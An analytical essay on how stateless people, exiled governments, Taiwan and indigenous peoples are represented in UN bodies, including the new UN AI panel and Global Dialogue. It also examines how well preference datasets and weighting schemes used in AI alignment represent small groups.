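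Written evidence is harder to block. The Human Rights Council regularly reviews every country's record and accepts information from organizations without consultative status, so UNPO and its members can submit evidence. Their submissions are much less useful if the government under review stays away. Headlines on a UNPO page (2026) show that in November 2025 the organization complained that the United States had refused to take part in its own review, and that the refusal affected unrepresented territories such as Guam and the District of Columbia.

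### Former members that joined the UN

Six former members of UNPO now have seats at the UN: Estonia, Latvia, Armenia, Georgia, Palau and Timor-Leste. Similar territories that never belonged to UNPO did just as well, so this record is less impressive than it looks.

Estonia and Latvia, both UNPO members, joined the UN on 17 September 1991, less than two weeks after the Soviet Union recognized their independence. Lithuania, which had not been a UNPO member, joined the same day. In all, 12 former Soviet republics entered the UN between that day and July 1992. Four of them had belonged to UNPO, including Georgia, the last to enter. Palau, also a UNPO member, was part of a Pacific territory that the United States administered for the UN. The Marshall Islands and Micronesia, from the same territory, never belonged to UNPO and joined the UN three years before Palau.

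Timor-Leste has no such close comparison. Indonesia invaded it in 1975, and the UN never accepted the annexation. After Indonesia's dictator fell, the new Indonesian government agreed to a vote on independence, which the UN organized in 1999. Timor-Leste joined the UN in 2002. Contacts and training from UNPO may have helped Timorese diplomats, but they cannot explain why Indonesia agreed to the vote.

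All six joined after the state that ruled them had collapsed or agreed to their independence. Tibet has been a member of UNPO since 1991, but China has neither collapsed nor agreed to Tibetan independence.

### The Tibetan parliament in exile

The Dalai Lama, then Tibet's political as well as religious leader, fled to India in 1959 after an uprising against Chinese rule and re-established his government there. Nearly 150,000 Tibetans now live in exile. Their government, the Central Tibetan Administration, is based in Dharamshala in northern India. In 2011 the Dalai Lama gave up his political authority to elected leaders, the most senior of whom is called the Sikyong.

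*The Charter of Tibetans-in-Exile* (Tibetan Parliament-in-Exile, 2021) grants citizenship to everyone born in Tibet to a Tibetan family and to Tibetans born abroad, and it allows a child with one Tibetan parent to become a citizen. Citizens can vote from 18, but in practice they must also be outside Tibet and register. The administration issues a Green Book, which serves as an identity document for a nationality that no state recognizes. The book records each person's "voluntary contribution", though the charter lists this contribution among a citizen's duties. Officials use the book to check voters' ages, and candidates must have a valid one.

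The parliament has 45 members. The registration figures in the table come from *Free, fair and transparent Tibetan parliamentary election spotlights success of Tibetan democracy* (2026), an account of the system by the International Campaign for Tibet, an advocacy group.

| Seats | Who elects them | Registered voters | Voters per seat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30, ten for each traditional province | Tibetans in India, Nepal and Bhutan | 56,749 | 1,892 |
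| 5, of which two for the Americas, two for Europe and Africa, and one for the rest of Asia and Australasia | Tibetans living there | 34,293 | 6,859 |
| 10, two for each of five religious traditions | Monks and nuns, as an extra vote | Included above | |

In elections for the Tibetan parliament in exile, Tibetans in South Asia vote by the province their family came from, regardless of where in the region they live now. A monk in India, who also votes for the religious seats, helps choose 12 members, while a voter in Toronto helps choose two and a voter in Tokyo one. Excluding the religious seats, a registered voter in South Asia has about 3.6 times the voting weight of one elsewhere.

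One argument for this arrangement is that equal seats for the three provinces keep the largest group of exiles from dominating the others. Another is that the provinces together cover all the land the exiles regard as Tibet, about half of which lies outside what China calls the Tibet Autonomous Region. But Tibetans are steadily leaving the Indian settlements for other countries, and each one who does moves out of the group that the arrangement favours. The charter lets the parliament add seats for regions abroad, though voters in South Asia elect most of its members.

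### The 2026 election

Voting for the Sikyong and parliament takes place in two rounds, but a candidate for Sikyong who wins more than 60% of the vote in the first round is elected without a second. On 1 February 2026 the incumbent, Penpa Tsering, received 61.025%, according to the Central Tibetan Administration (2026). The parliamentary election followed on 26 April.

| Round | Registered | Voted | Turnout |
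|---|---|---|---|
| Final round of the previous election | 83,080 | 63,991 | 77% |
| February 2026 | 91,073 | 51,140 | 56% |
| April 2026 | 91,073 | 41,638 | 46% |

The earlier figures come from *Sikyong Penpa Tsering Wins Second Term in First Round* (Tibet Express) and the 2026 figures from *Election Commission announces 2026 final election results, voter turnout drops to 45.71%* (Nyidon, 2026). The International Campaign for Tibet suggests that fewer people voted in April because they already knew who the Sikyong would be. That is plausible, but it does not explain why turnout in February, before they knew, was 21 points lower than in the previous final round.

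Some Tibetans could not vote even in exile. Three days before the April vote, the election commission barred a district in Nepal because of alleged irregularities there in February. It then reversed the decision, but no voting took place, and a resident challenged this in the exile administration's court. Journalists asked whether the disputed votes could have affected Tsering's victory. Even if all of them had gone to him, officials would have had to throw out about 1,300 to bring his share down to 60%. Thousands of Tibetan soldiers in an Indian force also do not vote, and the commission failed to change this.

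Seven foreign observers from an Asian election network watched the April vote in India and found it organized and credible, according to the International Campaign for Tibet (2026). The Campaign helped run the mission and supports the exile administration, so the verdict is less independent than it sounds. But losing candidates seem to have accepted most of the results, and the commission published full totals, which many UN members do not do.

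### Tibetans in Tibet

China's 2020 census counted about 7 million Tibetans, and none of those living in Tibet could take part in this election. Registered voters make up little more than 1% of all Tibetans. The charter still gives the exile leaders the authority to represent "all Tibetans in Tibet and in exile".

In 1995 the Dalai Lama proposed a referendum on the Tibetan movement's political aims, but said that a fair one would be impossible inside Tibet. The exile government held an opinion poll instead. According to the International Campaign for Tibet's *Tibetan Democracy and the Central Tibetan Administration* (2026), more than 64% of responses favoured either the "Middle Way", which seeks autonomy within China, or whatever the Dalai Lama decided. The poll cannot show how many people wanted autonomy and how many simply trusted him to decide.

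Of the exile parliament's 45 members, 25 were born in Tibet and left after 1980. They know life under Chinese rule at first hand, but some of them left decades ago, and nobody still living in Tibet chose them.

The Dalai Lama has more obvious support inside Tibet than any elected exile. Neither India nor the United States formally recognizes the exile administration as the Tibetans' representative, and foreign governments have mostly dealt with it through him. He turned 91 in July 2026. After his death, these governments will have to decide whether to deal with the elected leaders directly, and China will probably press them not to.

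### Myanmar's disputed seat

Who should represent Myanmar at the UN has been in dispute since the army overthrew the elected government in February 2021. Nobody proposes to take away the country's seat, which it has held since 1948.

The ambassador, Kyaw Moe Tun, condemned the coup in the General Assembly that month, and the army dismissed him the next day. He has remained in New York and speaks for the National Unity Government, which politicians elected in 2020 and their allies formed to oppose the army. The army nominated Aung Thurein, a former colonel, to replace him. In September 2026 Myanmar's military-backed government announced that it had revoked Kyaw Moe Tun's status, according to AsiaOne's *Myanmar government revokes status and seeks action against UN envoy* (2026).

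The Assembly's credentials committee examines such claims. Its nine members this year are China, Russia, the United States, the Bahamas, Belgium, Benin, Jamaica, Uganda and Vanuatu. On 2 December 2026 the committee put off a decision, as it first did in 2021, and Kyaw Moe Tun kept Myanmar's seat, according to DVB's *Ambassador Kyaw Moe Tun retains Myanmar’s seat at the United Nations* (2026). Under the Assembly's rules, if another member challenges a delegate's credentials, the delegate keeps the seat provisionally until the Assembly decides.

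The postponement let China and the United States avoid a vote on which they would probably have disagreed, and it committed neither of them to the National Unity Government. It was therefore weaker than the "principled decision" and public rejection of the army that 191 organizations described in *UNGA Keeps Ambassador Kyaw Moe Tun* (2026), a statement published by Burma Campaign UK.

Other UN bodies have treated Myanmar differently. The army's representatives defended the country at the International Court of Justice in The Hague, in the genocide case brought by The Gambia, while the rival government represented it in New York. On 19 November 2026 the court found that Myanmar had committed genocide against the Rohingya in 2016 and 2017, a judgment that binds the state regardless of who represents it.

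### No seat, or the wrong person in it

Any permanent member of the Security Council can block the admission of a new UN member, but the General Assembly decides by majority vote who holds an existing seat. The people of a would-be member have no vote while governments delay a decision on admission, whereas someone still casts Myanmar's vote while governments put off deciding who represents it. The 1971 vote on China began as a dispute over who held an existing seat, and it left Taiwan without one.

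Keeping the incumbent is convenient for the Assembly but does not consistently favor democracy. After Vietnam drove the Khmer Rouge from power in Cambodia in 1979, Khmer Rouge delegates kept the country's seat for years, although the regime had killed well over a million Cambodians and now controlled little of the country. In 1997, when two Cambodian delegations claimed the seat, the committee postponed its decision and left the seat empty. An empty seat avoids rewarding the wrong side but leaves everyone in the country unrepresented.

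Changing who holds a state's seat may also do little for people who already had no say. Most Rohingya could not vote in Myanmar's 2020 election, so the National Unity Government cannot claim that the election gave it a mandate from them. It has since promised them citizenship, but they will still have to rely on that promise if it keeps the seat.

### The objection that exiles have no mandate

Nyidon (2026) reports in *China dismisses Tibetan exile polls as “institutional illusion” lacking legitimacy* that the Chinese newspaper Global Times dismissed the Tibetan vote as an "election without land". The objection deserves an answer, even though China itself allows no free elections, because exiles are often wealthier, more political or more hostile to the government than the people they left behind. Myanmar's opposition has a related problem, because the five-year term of the parliament elected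 in 2020 has run out.

Supporters of exile bodies reply that a government that blocks a vote at home should not benefit from the lack of one. If it did, every government would have a reason to ban elections in territories it feared losing. This is a good argument against ignoring the exiles altogether, but it does not show that people at home support them, and nobody can know how Tibetans in Tibet would vote until they can vote safely.

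How much of a mandate an exile body needs depends on what it wants to do. It needs none to report arrests or school closures, since others can check the reports. But an election among 91,000 Tibetan exiles is a weak basis for accepting a settlement on behalf of millions of people. A global body could reasonably give the Tibetan administration a voting weight based on the exiles who can vote for it. Counting all Tibetans instead would make that weight almost 80 times as large, and most of it would come from people who had no part in choosing the administration.

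Leaders who were not elected even by exiles have a weaker claim to represent a people, and several groups may claim to represent the same one. The World Uyghur Congress represents the Uyghurs in UNPO, but a self-described government in exile in Washington disputes its leadership and insists on full independence. UNPO has to choose between them because it allows only one organization for each people. A body that only needed evidence about conditions in Xinjiang could hear from both.

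## Who takes part in the United Nations bodies on AI

The UN has two new bodies on artificial intelligence, a scientific panel that writes reports and a yearly conference called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Both gather evidence and opinions, so they could include people without a recognized state more easily than a body that votes. The General Assembly created them on 26 August 2025 in resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning*. The resolution covers only non-military AI. It mentions governments, companies, donors and developing countries, but not observer states, indigenous peoples or stateless people.

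### How experts get onto the panel

The panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity, so none of them formally represents a country. Experts apply through an open call, the Secretary-General recommends 40 of them, and the Assembly appoints them. He must consider expertise, range of disciplines, gender and geography, and include candidates from countries at different levels of technological development. He must also give "due consideration" to nominations from member states. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees cannot serve.

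More than 2,600 people were candidates for the first panel, whose term began in February 2026. According to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*, the Assembly approved the Secretary-General's list by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions. The United States and Paraguay voted against it, and the United States called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. Ukraine, which abstained, was concerned about a possible conflict of interest involving an expert Russia had nominated. Governments evidently care who nominated a member, even though the resolution says members serve in their personal capacity.

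If each panel member has one nationality, at least 153 of the 193 UN member states have no national on the panel. But those states could still put forward candidates and vote on the list. Palestine and the Holy See had no vote on it.

The resolution does not prevent stateless experts from serving, and its limit of two experts per nationality would not affect them. But because the UN treats Taiwan as a province of China, Taiwanese and mainland Chinese candidates might have to compete for the same two places. The resolution does not settle this.

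If the 40 seats were allocated by population, indigenous people would hold about two. The resolution reserves none for them, and a Sami scientist from Norway would count towards the geographical balance as a Norwegian. Any indigenous member would serve as an individual and would not have been chosen by an indigenous people.

### Ways into the Dialogue

The resolution opens the Dialogue to "Governments and all relevant stakeholders" without defining a stakeholder. According to eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, stakeholders for the first meeting included UN observers, non-governmental organizations (NGOs), universities and companies, but nobody could attend solely in a personal capacity. The United Nations required everyone to upload a passport or national identity document. Participants from NGOs, universities and companies also needed a letter of nomination from their organization.

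| | Say over the panel | Way into the Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Member states | Nominate experts and vote on the list | As governments |
| Observer states | No vote | As observers |
| Indigenous governments | No vote | As organizations |
| Stateless people | No vote | Through an organization, with an identity document |
| Taiwan's government | No vote | None |

Observer states are the best placed of the four groups without a vote. The Dialogue takes no votes, so not having one puts them at little disadvantage there. They can also respond to the panel, whose co-chairs report to the Assembly up to twice a year. At a briefing in June 2026, the Holy See (2026) welcomed the panel's work and quoted the pope on how hard it is to predict the effects of new technologies.

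An indigenous government had to register as an organization, like a company or a charity. This was easier in one respect than registering for most UN meetings, because the rules did not require consultative status. A letter signed by the head of a people's council could have been enough. But the organizers reviewed every application, and the published rules contained no criteria for judging whether an organization spoke for a people.

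Stateless people faced two obstacles because they needed an organization to nominate them and a kind of document that many of them do not have. Some hold a travel document from the country where they live, but the rules did not make clear whether this would be accepted. A Haudenosaunee delegate with a passport like Deskaheh's would have faced the same uncertainty.

Individuals could, however, send written submissions. The United Nations' *FAQ* reports that 1,532 submissions from organizations and individuals helped shape the agenda. Like petitions to the League, they count only as information, but the UN has put them online.

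Taiwan's government fits none of the categories for governments. A Taiwanese engineer could have applied through a company or university, but UN offices have in the past turned away visitors whose only identification was a Taiwanese passport. The Dialogue's rules do not mention this problem. The government's absence matters more in AI than in most fields because factories in Taiwan make most of the world's advanced AI chips. Other governments can discuss access to computing power at the Dialogue without hearing from the one that regulates those factories.

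### The first Dialogue, July 2026

The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The UN counted more than 3,000 participants, delegations from 163 countries and more than 1,000 other organizations. According to the Global Network Initiative's *Report on Designing AI Governance*, one of the co-chairs, the Estonian ambassador Rein Tammsaar, had given figures on 8 July of 2,200 participants, over 100 countries and 1,800 "entities". The two counts probably used different definitions. Neither shows how many participants came from indigenous institutions.

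Speaking time was short for everyone. The programme allotted governments three and a half hours for plenary speeches, enough for 70 speeches of three minutes each, and other participants one hour. The four thematic sessions had more room for speakers. A government and another participant co-chaired each one, and both governments and other participants could sign up to speak.

The co-chairs then published a summary with four points of "emerging convergence": AI holds promise if people weigh its benefits against its risks; gaps in infrastructure, data and skills affect which countries can develop and govern it; human rights, especially children's, need protection; and no government or company can govern AI alone. In the UN's account of these points, children are the only group singled out, and the gaps are between countries. The summary records the co-chairs' own observations and is not binding.

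The other co-chair, the Salvadoran ambassador Egriselda López, acknowledged at the meeting on 8 July that some groups were missing, including indigenous peoples, environmental groups and women's groups. She attributed this partly to language barriers and urged participants to organize so that these groups would attend next time. But language barriers do not explain the rules on documents and nominations, which the organizers set. The organizers also controlled most of the travel support, which went to selected participants from developing countries, so a Sami or Māori delegate who could not afford the fare would not have qualified for it.

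Five coalitions of civil society groups concluded in the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026) that women and indigenous peoples were "insufficiently represented". They asked for help with visas, speaking roles for organizations that represent marginalized groups, and at least two weeks' notice of changes to panels.

American visa refusals may be a bigger problem at the second Dialogue, which is due in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. The Permanent Forum on Indigenous Issues met in New York until 1 May in 2026. If it keeps similar dates in 2027, indigenous delegates who get visas could attend both meetings on one trip.

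### What the indigenous forums had already recommended

The UN Permanent Forum on Indigenous Issues' *Draft report* (2025), dated 2 May, recommended that UN entities involved in developing, governing or applying AI include indigenous peoples in their processes. The Forum also offered to help those entities find experts in both AI and indigenous rights. The Assembly created both bodies less than four months later in resolution 79/325, which mentions neither the recommendation nor the offer.

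At the Forum's 2026 session, its former chair Hindou Oumarou Ibrahim, a Mbororo from Chad, presented a study of how AI could help or harm indigenous peoples. Mongabay reports, for example, that herders in Chad combine their own maps with satellite data and predictive tools to anticipate droughts and keep routes open for their animals. But drones and mapping tools can also reveal the location of sacred sites, and data centres need water, energy and minerals that often come from indigenous land. Te Ao Māori News' *Indigenous land defenders are being killed, AI is scraping their knowledge* (2026) reports that Ibrahim also warned of "digital extractivism", in which AI companies take stories and medicinal knowledge from the internet without consent.

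The Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples held a panel on AI in Geneva the week after the Dialogue. Many of the people López had missed were therefore in the city a few days too late to attend the Dialogue. Holding both meetings in the same week would have let them attend both for one fare, though the UN had tied the Dialogue to a large AI conference that began on 7 July.

### What speakers asked for in Geneva

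A United Nations transcript of the Expert Mechanism's panel shows broad agreement that indigenous peoples should help to govern AI and much less agreement on how. Maren Storslett of Norway's Sami Parliament said they were largely missing from the processes that write AI rules, and that they should take a leading role at every level, including the UN. Other speakers made more specific proposals:

| Who proposed it | Proposal |
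|---|---|
| Asia Indigenous Peoples Caucus | Guidance on AI from the Expert Mechanism, developed with indigenous peoples |
| A legal scholar from Mordovia State University in Russia | An international strategy or plan of action, and a way to complain about violations |
| Noelani Arista, a Hawaiian historian | A standing working group, and a global document on indigenous knowledge |
| International Indian Treaty Council | A study of data centres' water use, and support for a moratorium on building them |
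| Action for Human Rights | Indigenous councils with a veto over public-sector AI projects |

The veto would give indigenous peoples the most power, but it would have to come from national law. The Expert Mechanism can act on the request for guidance on its own. In its written statement, *EMRIP19* (2026), the Asia Indigenous Peoples Caucus also asked for money for infrastructure that communities control, since many in Asia have no reliable internet.

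Australia called indigenous peoples "active partners and decision makers", and the European Union, Norway, Finland, Canada, Colombia, Mexico and Cuba supported their participation in some form. None of them proposed a place for indigenous peoples on the scientific panel or a separate status at the Dialogue. Australia also mentioned its planned AI Safety Institute. Later that morning, Anne Dennis of the New South Wales Aboriginal Land Council said that her organization had looked up the institute and found no indigenous researchers or projects there.

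An official of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technology, invited indigenous experts to help write technical standards for AI. This may be one of the more useful offers, because these standards can affect how systems work long before any government regulates them. But he said participation would follow ITU membership rules. An indigenous government would need a member state or member organization to bring it in, unless it could join as an organization itself.

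The panel also heard from peoples whose status governments dispute. The Khmer Krom of the Mekong Delta, whom Vietnam does not recognize as indigenous, spoke through their own federation. Their representative feared that AI systems trained on official records would present Vietnam's position as fact. A speaker from a Circassian association in Turkey made a similar complaint on behalf of Abkhazia, a breakaway region of Georgia that only Russia and a few other states recognize. Georgia considers Abkhazia occupied territory and would no doubt make the same complaint about data from the Abkhaz side.

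A speaker for the Mong, who object to being classed as Hmong, complained that search engines and AI systems misidentify them. The speaker spelled out the name, but it still appeared as "Hmong" in the UN's automatic transcript.

None of this goes directly to the Dialogue. The Expert Mechanism will include the discussion in its annual report to the Human Rights Council, and the Dialogue's co-chairs may read that report but don't have to. Each thematic session already has a co-chair from outside government, so the quickest remedy would be for the organizers to invite a body such as the Sami Parliament to fill one of those posts in 2027. This would not need a new resolution, and governments that oppose a new UN status for indigenous peoples would have less reason to object because nobody votes in the Dialogue.

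### The call for a framework within a year

The Dialogue may become more than a place for governments to talk. On 23 November 2026 the Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*. When he opened the Dialogue in July, he said that it gave "every country a seat at the table", according to ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026).

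Resolution 79/325 already provides a possible route to such a framework. The co-chairs of the 2027 Dialogue, the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, must hold "intergovernmental consultations to agree on common understandings" about priorities for governing AI. They must consider other participants' contributions, but only governments can agree to the understandings. The results will inform a review of the UN's digital policy at the Assembly session that opens in September 2027, two months before Guterres's deadline. The Assembly may also decide then whether the panel and the Dialogue continue.

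If the Assembly adopted a framework, Palestine could propose amendments but not vote on them, and the Holy See would have fewer rights than Palestine. Taiwan could not propose amendments or vote, but it might still come under pressure to apply the framework to its chip exports. Indigenous governments would have to rely on sympathetic delegations, as they do now, because the Assembly will not appoint anyone to lead its next negotiations on their status until September 2029 at the earliest. If governments meet the deadline for the framework, it will be almost two years old by then.

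## Giving these groups a voice in setting AI values

AI companies already shape how their systems answer through training, without waiting for governments to agree on a framework, and a few ask the public how the systems should answer. A company can consult people in Taiwan or stateless people without any government voting on it, but so far these consultations have reached very few of them.

### How people's views get into a model

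After a language model has learned to predict text from a huge collection of documents, developers train it to behave like an assistant, most often through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A second model learns to predict their choices, and developers train the first model to give answers that the second scores highly. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, object that averaging everyone's choices into one score lets the majority's preferences absorb those of minorities.

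They also analysed what 1,500 people wrote when asked how an AI system should behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, but people meant different things by it. Some wanted sources, some wanted expert opinion and some wanted unpopular views included. These differences matter to peoples whose status governments dispute. An assistant that treated official sources as the truth would repeat Vietnam's account of the Khmer Krom, as the Khmer Krom representative feared in Geneva.

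Developers can also give a model written principles. *The urban right to AI* (2026) lists Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI, which drew such principles from the public, as a participatory project. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale point out that only Americans took part.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a consultation about the company's Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. About 1,000 people living in 19 countries ranked four answers to each of up to 20 prompts on contested subjects. A model that applied the Model Spec to the same answers agreed with the participants about 80% of the time. Researchers and an AI system turned the disagreements into proposed changes, and the company's internal reviewers decided which to adopt. The participants never saw the final proposals, so they had no say in how the company used their rankings.

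Participants also wrote and rated criteria for a good answer, and *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) published these in two versions. The short version keeps up to four compatible criteria with high average ratings per prompt, and *CoVal* concedes that it often reflects the dominant views among participants. The full version keeps conflicting criteria and gives individual participants more influence. It weights each criterion by its average rating times the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. Since the fourth root of 16 is 2, a criterion that one person wrote and rated 10 has the same weight as one that 16 people rated 5 on average. Technical choices like this can matter to a small group as much as who gets recruited.

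### What recent datasets record

Researchers have published several large collections of preferences for training and testing models. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) recorded people's conversations with 21 models, and Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back about a third of the participants two years later for *PRISM-X*. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) presents the Community Alignment dataset, part of which is balanced by age, gender and ethnicity. For *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) used AI models to turn people's answers to an existing survey of values in 92 countries into realistic prompts and responses.

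| | People | Countries | Characteristics reported | Language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 1,500 | 75 | Birthplace, residence, ethnicity, religion and others | English |
| Community Alignment | About 3,500 | Brazil, France, India, Italy, United States | Age, gender, ethnicity, politics | Several |
| OpenAI's consultation | About 1,000 | 19 | Age, gender, race, education and others | Participants had to read English |
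| PLURAL | 2,000 | 20 | Sex, age and education, used for sampling | Survey in local languages, prompts in English |

None of these projects appears to identify stateless people. PRISM reports where participants were born and where they live, so a Rohingya born in a camp in Bangladesh would appear under Bangladesh. OpenAI's list of places of origin includes Aruba, the Faroe Islands and Hong Kong, which are not states, so such lists can include territories.

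PRISM also included few indigenous people. Kirk and colleagues count eight "Indigenous / First Peoples" participants among the original 1,500 and four among the 530 who returned. A sample of 1,500 that matched the world's population would have included about 86. Some indigenous participants may have described themselves as Asian, Hispanic or mixed. But only 60 of the 1,500 were born in Asia, where most indigenous people live, and 42% were born in Britain or the United States.

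Recruitment explains part of this. PRISM recruited its participants through Prolific, an online platform that pays people to take part in studies. Such platforms generally check identity and pay electronically, which rules out many people without papers. Agarwal and colleagues could not find enough people on Prolific in Malaysia or Zimbabwe to evaluate their models there.

PLURAL gives each country 100 respondents, whatever its population, much like a one-state, one-vote system. This makes sense for training a separate model for each country, which is how PLURAL tested the data. But PLURAL did not sample by ethnicity, so a people that makes up 1% of a country has a 37% chance of having nobody among the 100. The human evaluators chose the response "more typical of values commonly held" in their country. A model that accurately reflected a minority's values would do badly on that test.

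Researchers can also exclude small groups during analysis. In *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, a study of underrepresentation, Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) found only eight safety datasets, among 1,062 candidate records, that reported both the demographics and the geography of their raters. Four of the eight had an indigenous or Pacific Islander category, each with six to 30 people. The researchers then left out PRISM participants born in several countries that they could not assign to a cultural zone, including Afghanistan, Côte d'Ivoire and Sudan. In two other datasets, they dropped some ethnic groups that had only one or two members. These are normal statistical decisions, since nobody can estimate a group's views from one person, but they removed some of the least represented people from the analysis.

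The same study gives a practical reason to include more people. In six of the eight datasets, cultural background helped predict what people considered unsafe, even after accounting for the available demographic information. Roughly 10% of the items were likely to pass as safe even though people from some cultural background would consider them unsafe.

### Five people in ten thousand

Random samples include so few members of small groups that better recruitment alone would not solve the problem. Surveys usually aim for a margin of error of about 5 percentage points at 95% confidence. This takes about 385 respondents in the worst case, when opinion is evenly split (1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 0.05²). The number is nearly the same for a group of 100,000 as for a group of 100 million. The table assumes a world population of 8.3 billion.

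| Group | Expected among 10,000 people | World sample needed to include 385 |
|---|---|---|
| Stateless people in UNHCR's total | 5 | 710,000 |
| People in Taiwan | 28 | 138,000 |
| All indigenous people | 575 | 6,700 |
| One people of 100,000 | 0.1 | 32 million |

With 28 respondents, the margin of error for Taiwan would be about 19 points, too wide to show which side the majority takes on most questions. The 575 indigenous respondents would give a margin of about 4 points, but an average of Sami, Maya and Adivasi opinion would show little about what any one of those peoples thinks.

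Survey researchers usually oversample small groups, which means deliberately interviewing more of their members than a random sample would include. A survey of 10,000 people, for example, could include 385 who are stateless. Finding them would be difficult because nobody has a complete list of stateless people. Community organizations could introduce researchers to some, but those people may know one another and think alike, so researchers might need to interview twice as many to get the same precision.

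Researchers who want a world average then have to reweight the answers. Stateless people would be 3.85% of the sample but are only 0.054% of the population, so each of their answers would be reduced to about one seventy-first of its original weight. If 90% of the stateless respondents and 40% of everyone else wanted AI systems to describe disputed nationalities in people's own words, reweighting would lower overall support from 41.9% to 40.03%. Leaving stateless people out of the survey would give 40%.

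Reweighting is correct if each person should count once. Oversampling a small group gives a more precise estimate of its views, and reweighting then returns the group's influence on the average to its share of the population. The 90% figure is useful only if the researchers publish it separately and someone has to respond to it.

Developers probably can't replace the missing respondents with an AI model. When Kirk and colleagues had a model imitate each of their participants, it roughly reproduced the overall ranking of the systems they were testing but was much worse at predicting individual judgments. The imitations also resembled one another far more than the participants did. Saakyan and colleagues found that models could not reliably stand in for raters from different cultures. A model is unlikely to do better with stateless people, about whom it has less data.

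### Pooling everyone's answers

The simplest design is to survey a random sample of the world's adults, weight everyone equally and train the AI on the pooled answers. Like any random survey, it needs no register, and the answers can be anonymous.

Its weakness is that good overall results can hide bad ones for a minority. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* describes an experiment in which researchers used PRISM data to draw groups of 100 Americans and let each group choose its favourite model for everyone. All-white groups chose models that raised average satisfaction across the population but left non-white people worse off than representative groups did. Wu and Bodhwani (2026) give a more extreme hypothetical example in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*. An option is supported by 80% of one group and 20% of another group of equal size, but a model predicts the reverse. The prediction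 is off by 60 percentage points for each group, yet it exactly matches the overall support of 50%.

How much this harms a small group depends on what developers do with the answers. If a model must choose one answer, it will give the majority's. If it reproduces how common each opinion is, it will express a stateless minority's view very rarely. But a model can also present the range of views people hold on a question, which Wu and Bodhwani call Overton pluralism. A view from 385 interviews with stateless people could then appear in an answer however few people share it. In literature up to October 2026, Wu and Bodhwani found four studies that met their criteria for this approach, and all four treated the population as a whole instead of separating it by country or smaller group.

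### A minimum weight for every group

A developer could instead guarantee each group some influence on the average. Suppose it lists *K* groups and gives each a weight of

*w* = (1 − λ)*p* + λ/*K*

where *p* is the group's share of the population and λ is the part of the total weight that all groups share equally. With λ at 0, every person has the same weight. With λ at 1, every group does.

With λ = 0.2 and *K* = 20, every group gets at least 1% of the total weight. The weight of stateless people rises from 0.05% to 1.04% and Taiwan's from 0.28% to 1.22%, while the weight of a group with 20% of the population falls to 17%. Groups with less than 1/*K* of the population, here 5%, gain weight, and larger groups lose it.

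Even a weight 19 times as large changes little on most questions. In the example about disputed nationalities, total support would rise only to 40.5%. A minimum weight matters mainly when everyone else is almost evenly divided, as with the indigenous members' 39 votes in the IUCN.

The formula also rewards splitting. A group too small to get much from its population share has a weight of about 1%. If it splits in two, there are 21 groups, and each half gets 0.2 ÷ 21, or 0.95%, for a total of 1.9%. If it splits into ten, the parts get 6.9% in total. Any rule that sets weight only by size and gives small groups more than their population share has this problem, because each part of a group is smaller than the whole.

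The developer could make the parts of a divided group share its original 1%. This would remove the reward for splitting, but it would be unfair to a people that outsiders had wrongly grouped with its neighbours. The Mong, who object to being classed as Hmong, would have to share a weight with the people they want to be distinguished from. Somebody also has to decide which groups are on the list, and a company that sells in many countries may not want to offend governments that claim Taiwan or deny having indigenous peoples.

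Weighted averages of this kind also assume that everyone belongs to exactly one group, as Wu and Bodhwani note. A stateless member of a hill people in northern Thailand could belong to two, and would count twice unless the developer divided that person's weight between them.

A minimum weight also gives each respondent from a small group more influence. If a sample of 10,000 included only five stateless people, each would count as about 21 people, and one impostor could distort the group's position. Each would count as about a quarter of a person if the sample included 385 of them. A developer should therefore oversample a group before raising its weight.

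### Reserved seats in an assembly

A small group can also influence others by arguing with them. In a citizens' assembly, people from different backgrounds hear evidence, discuss a question for several days and make recommendations. According to *Position* (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026), assemblies typically have 50 to 200 members, and participants in such discussions do change their minds in response to evidence.

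If a developer chose 150 people at random from the whole world to advise on its models, it would have only about an 8% chance of including a stateless person and a 34% chance of including anyone from Taiwan. It would have to reserve seats to be sure of hearing from both groups. Two members in seats reserved for stateless people would have little voting power, but they could explain to the other 148 why a chatbot that assumes every user has a passport gives stateless people useless advice.

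Choosing the two is difficult. A Rohingya in a Bangladeshi camp and a Kurd whose family lost its nationality in Syria have very different problems, and stateless people have no common institution that could select delegates. A lottery among nominees of stateless-led organizations would at least keep the developer from picking the most agreeable candidates. Many indigenous peoples already have institutions that can choose delegates, although small peoples would probably have to share a seat.

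Members of an assembly are also more exposed than survey respondents, because other members see and hear them for days and recordings may circulate. Meeting online under pseudonyms would reduce the danger and remove the need for visas, but then a people could not easily check what its delegate had said.

AI tools could translate and summarize contributions, which would let many thousands of people take part. Enríquez and colleagues favour this but warn that AI-written summaries often underrepresent minority views. Holders of reserved seats could check the summary before the assembly voted on it.

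### When a people wants control

All these designs assume that a group wants to contribute. Some indigenous peoples care more about stopping others from using their languages and knowledge. Many of them refer to the CARE principles, which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published in September 2019.

CARE stands for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. Under these principles, data about a people should benefit that people, who should have authority over how others collect, use and share it. Anyone working with the data is responsible for showing how their work supports the people's self-determination, and should put the people's rights and well-being first from collection to reuse. The principles respond partly to the open data movement, which encourages researchers to make data easy to find and reuse but pays less attention to who gains from it.

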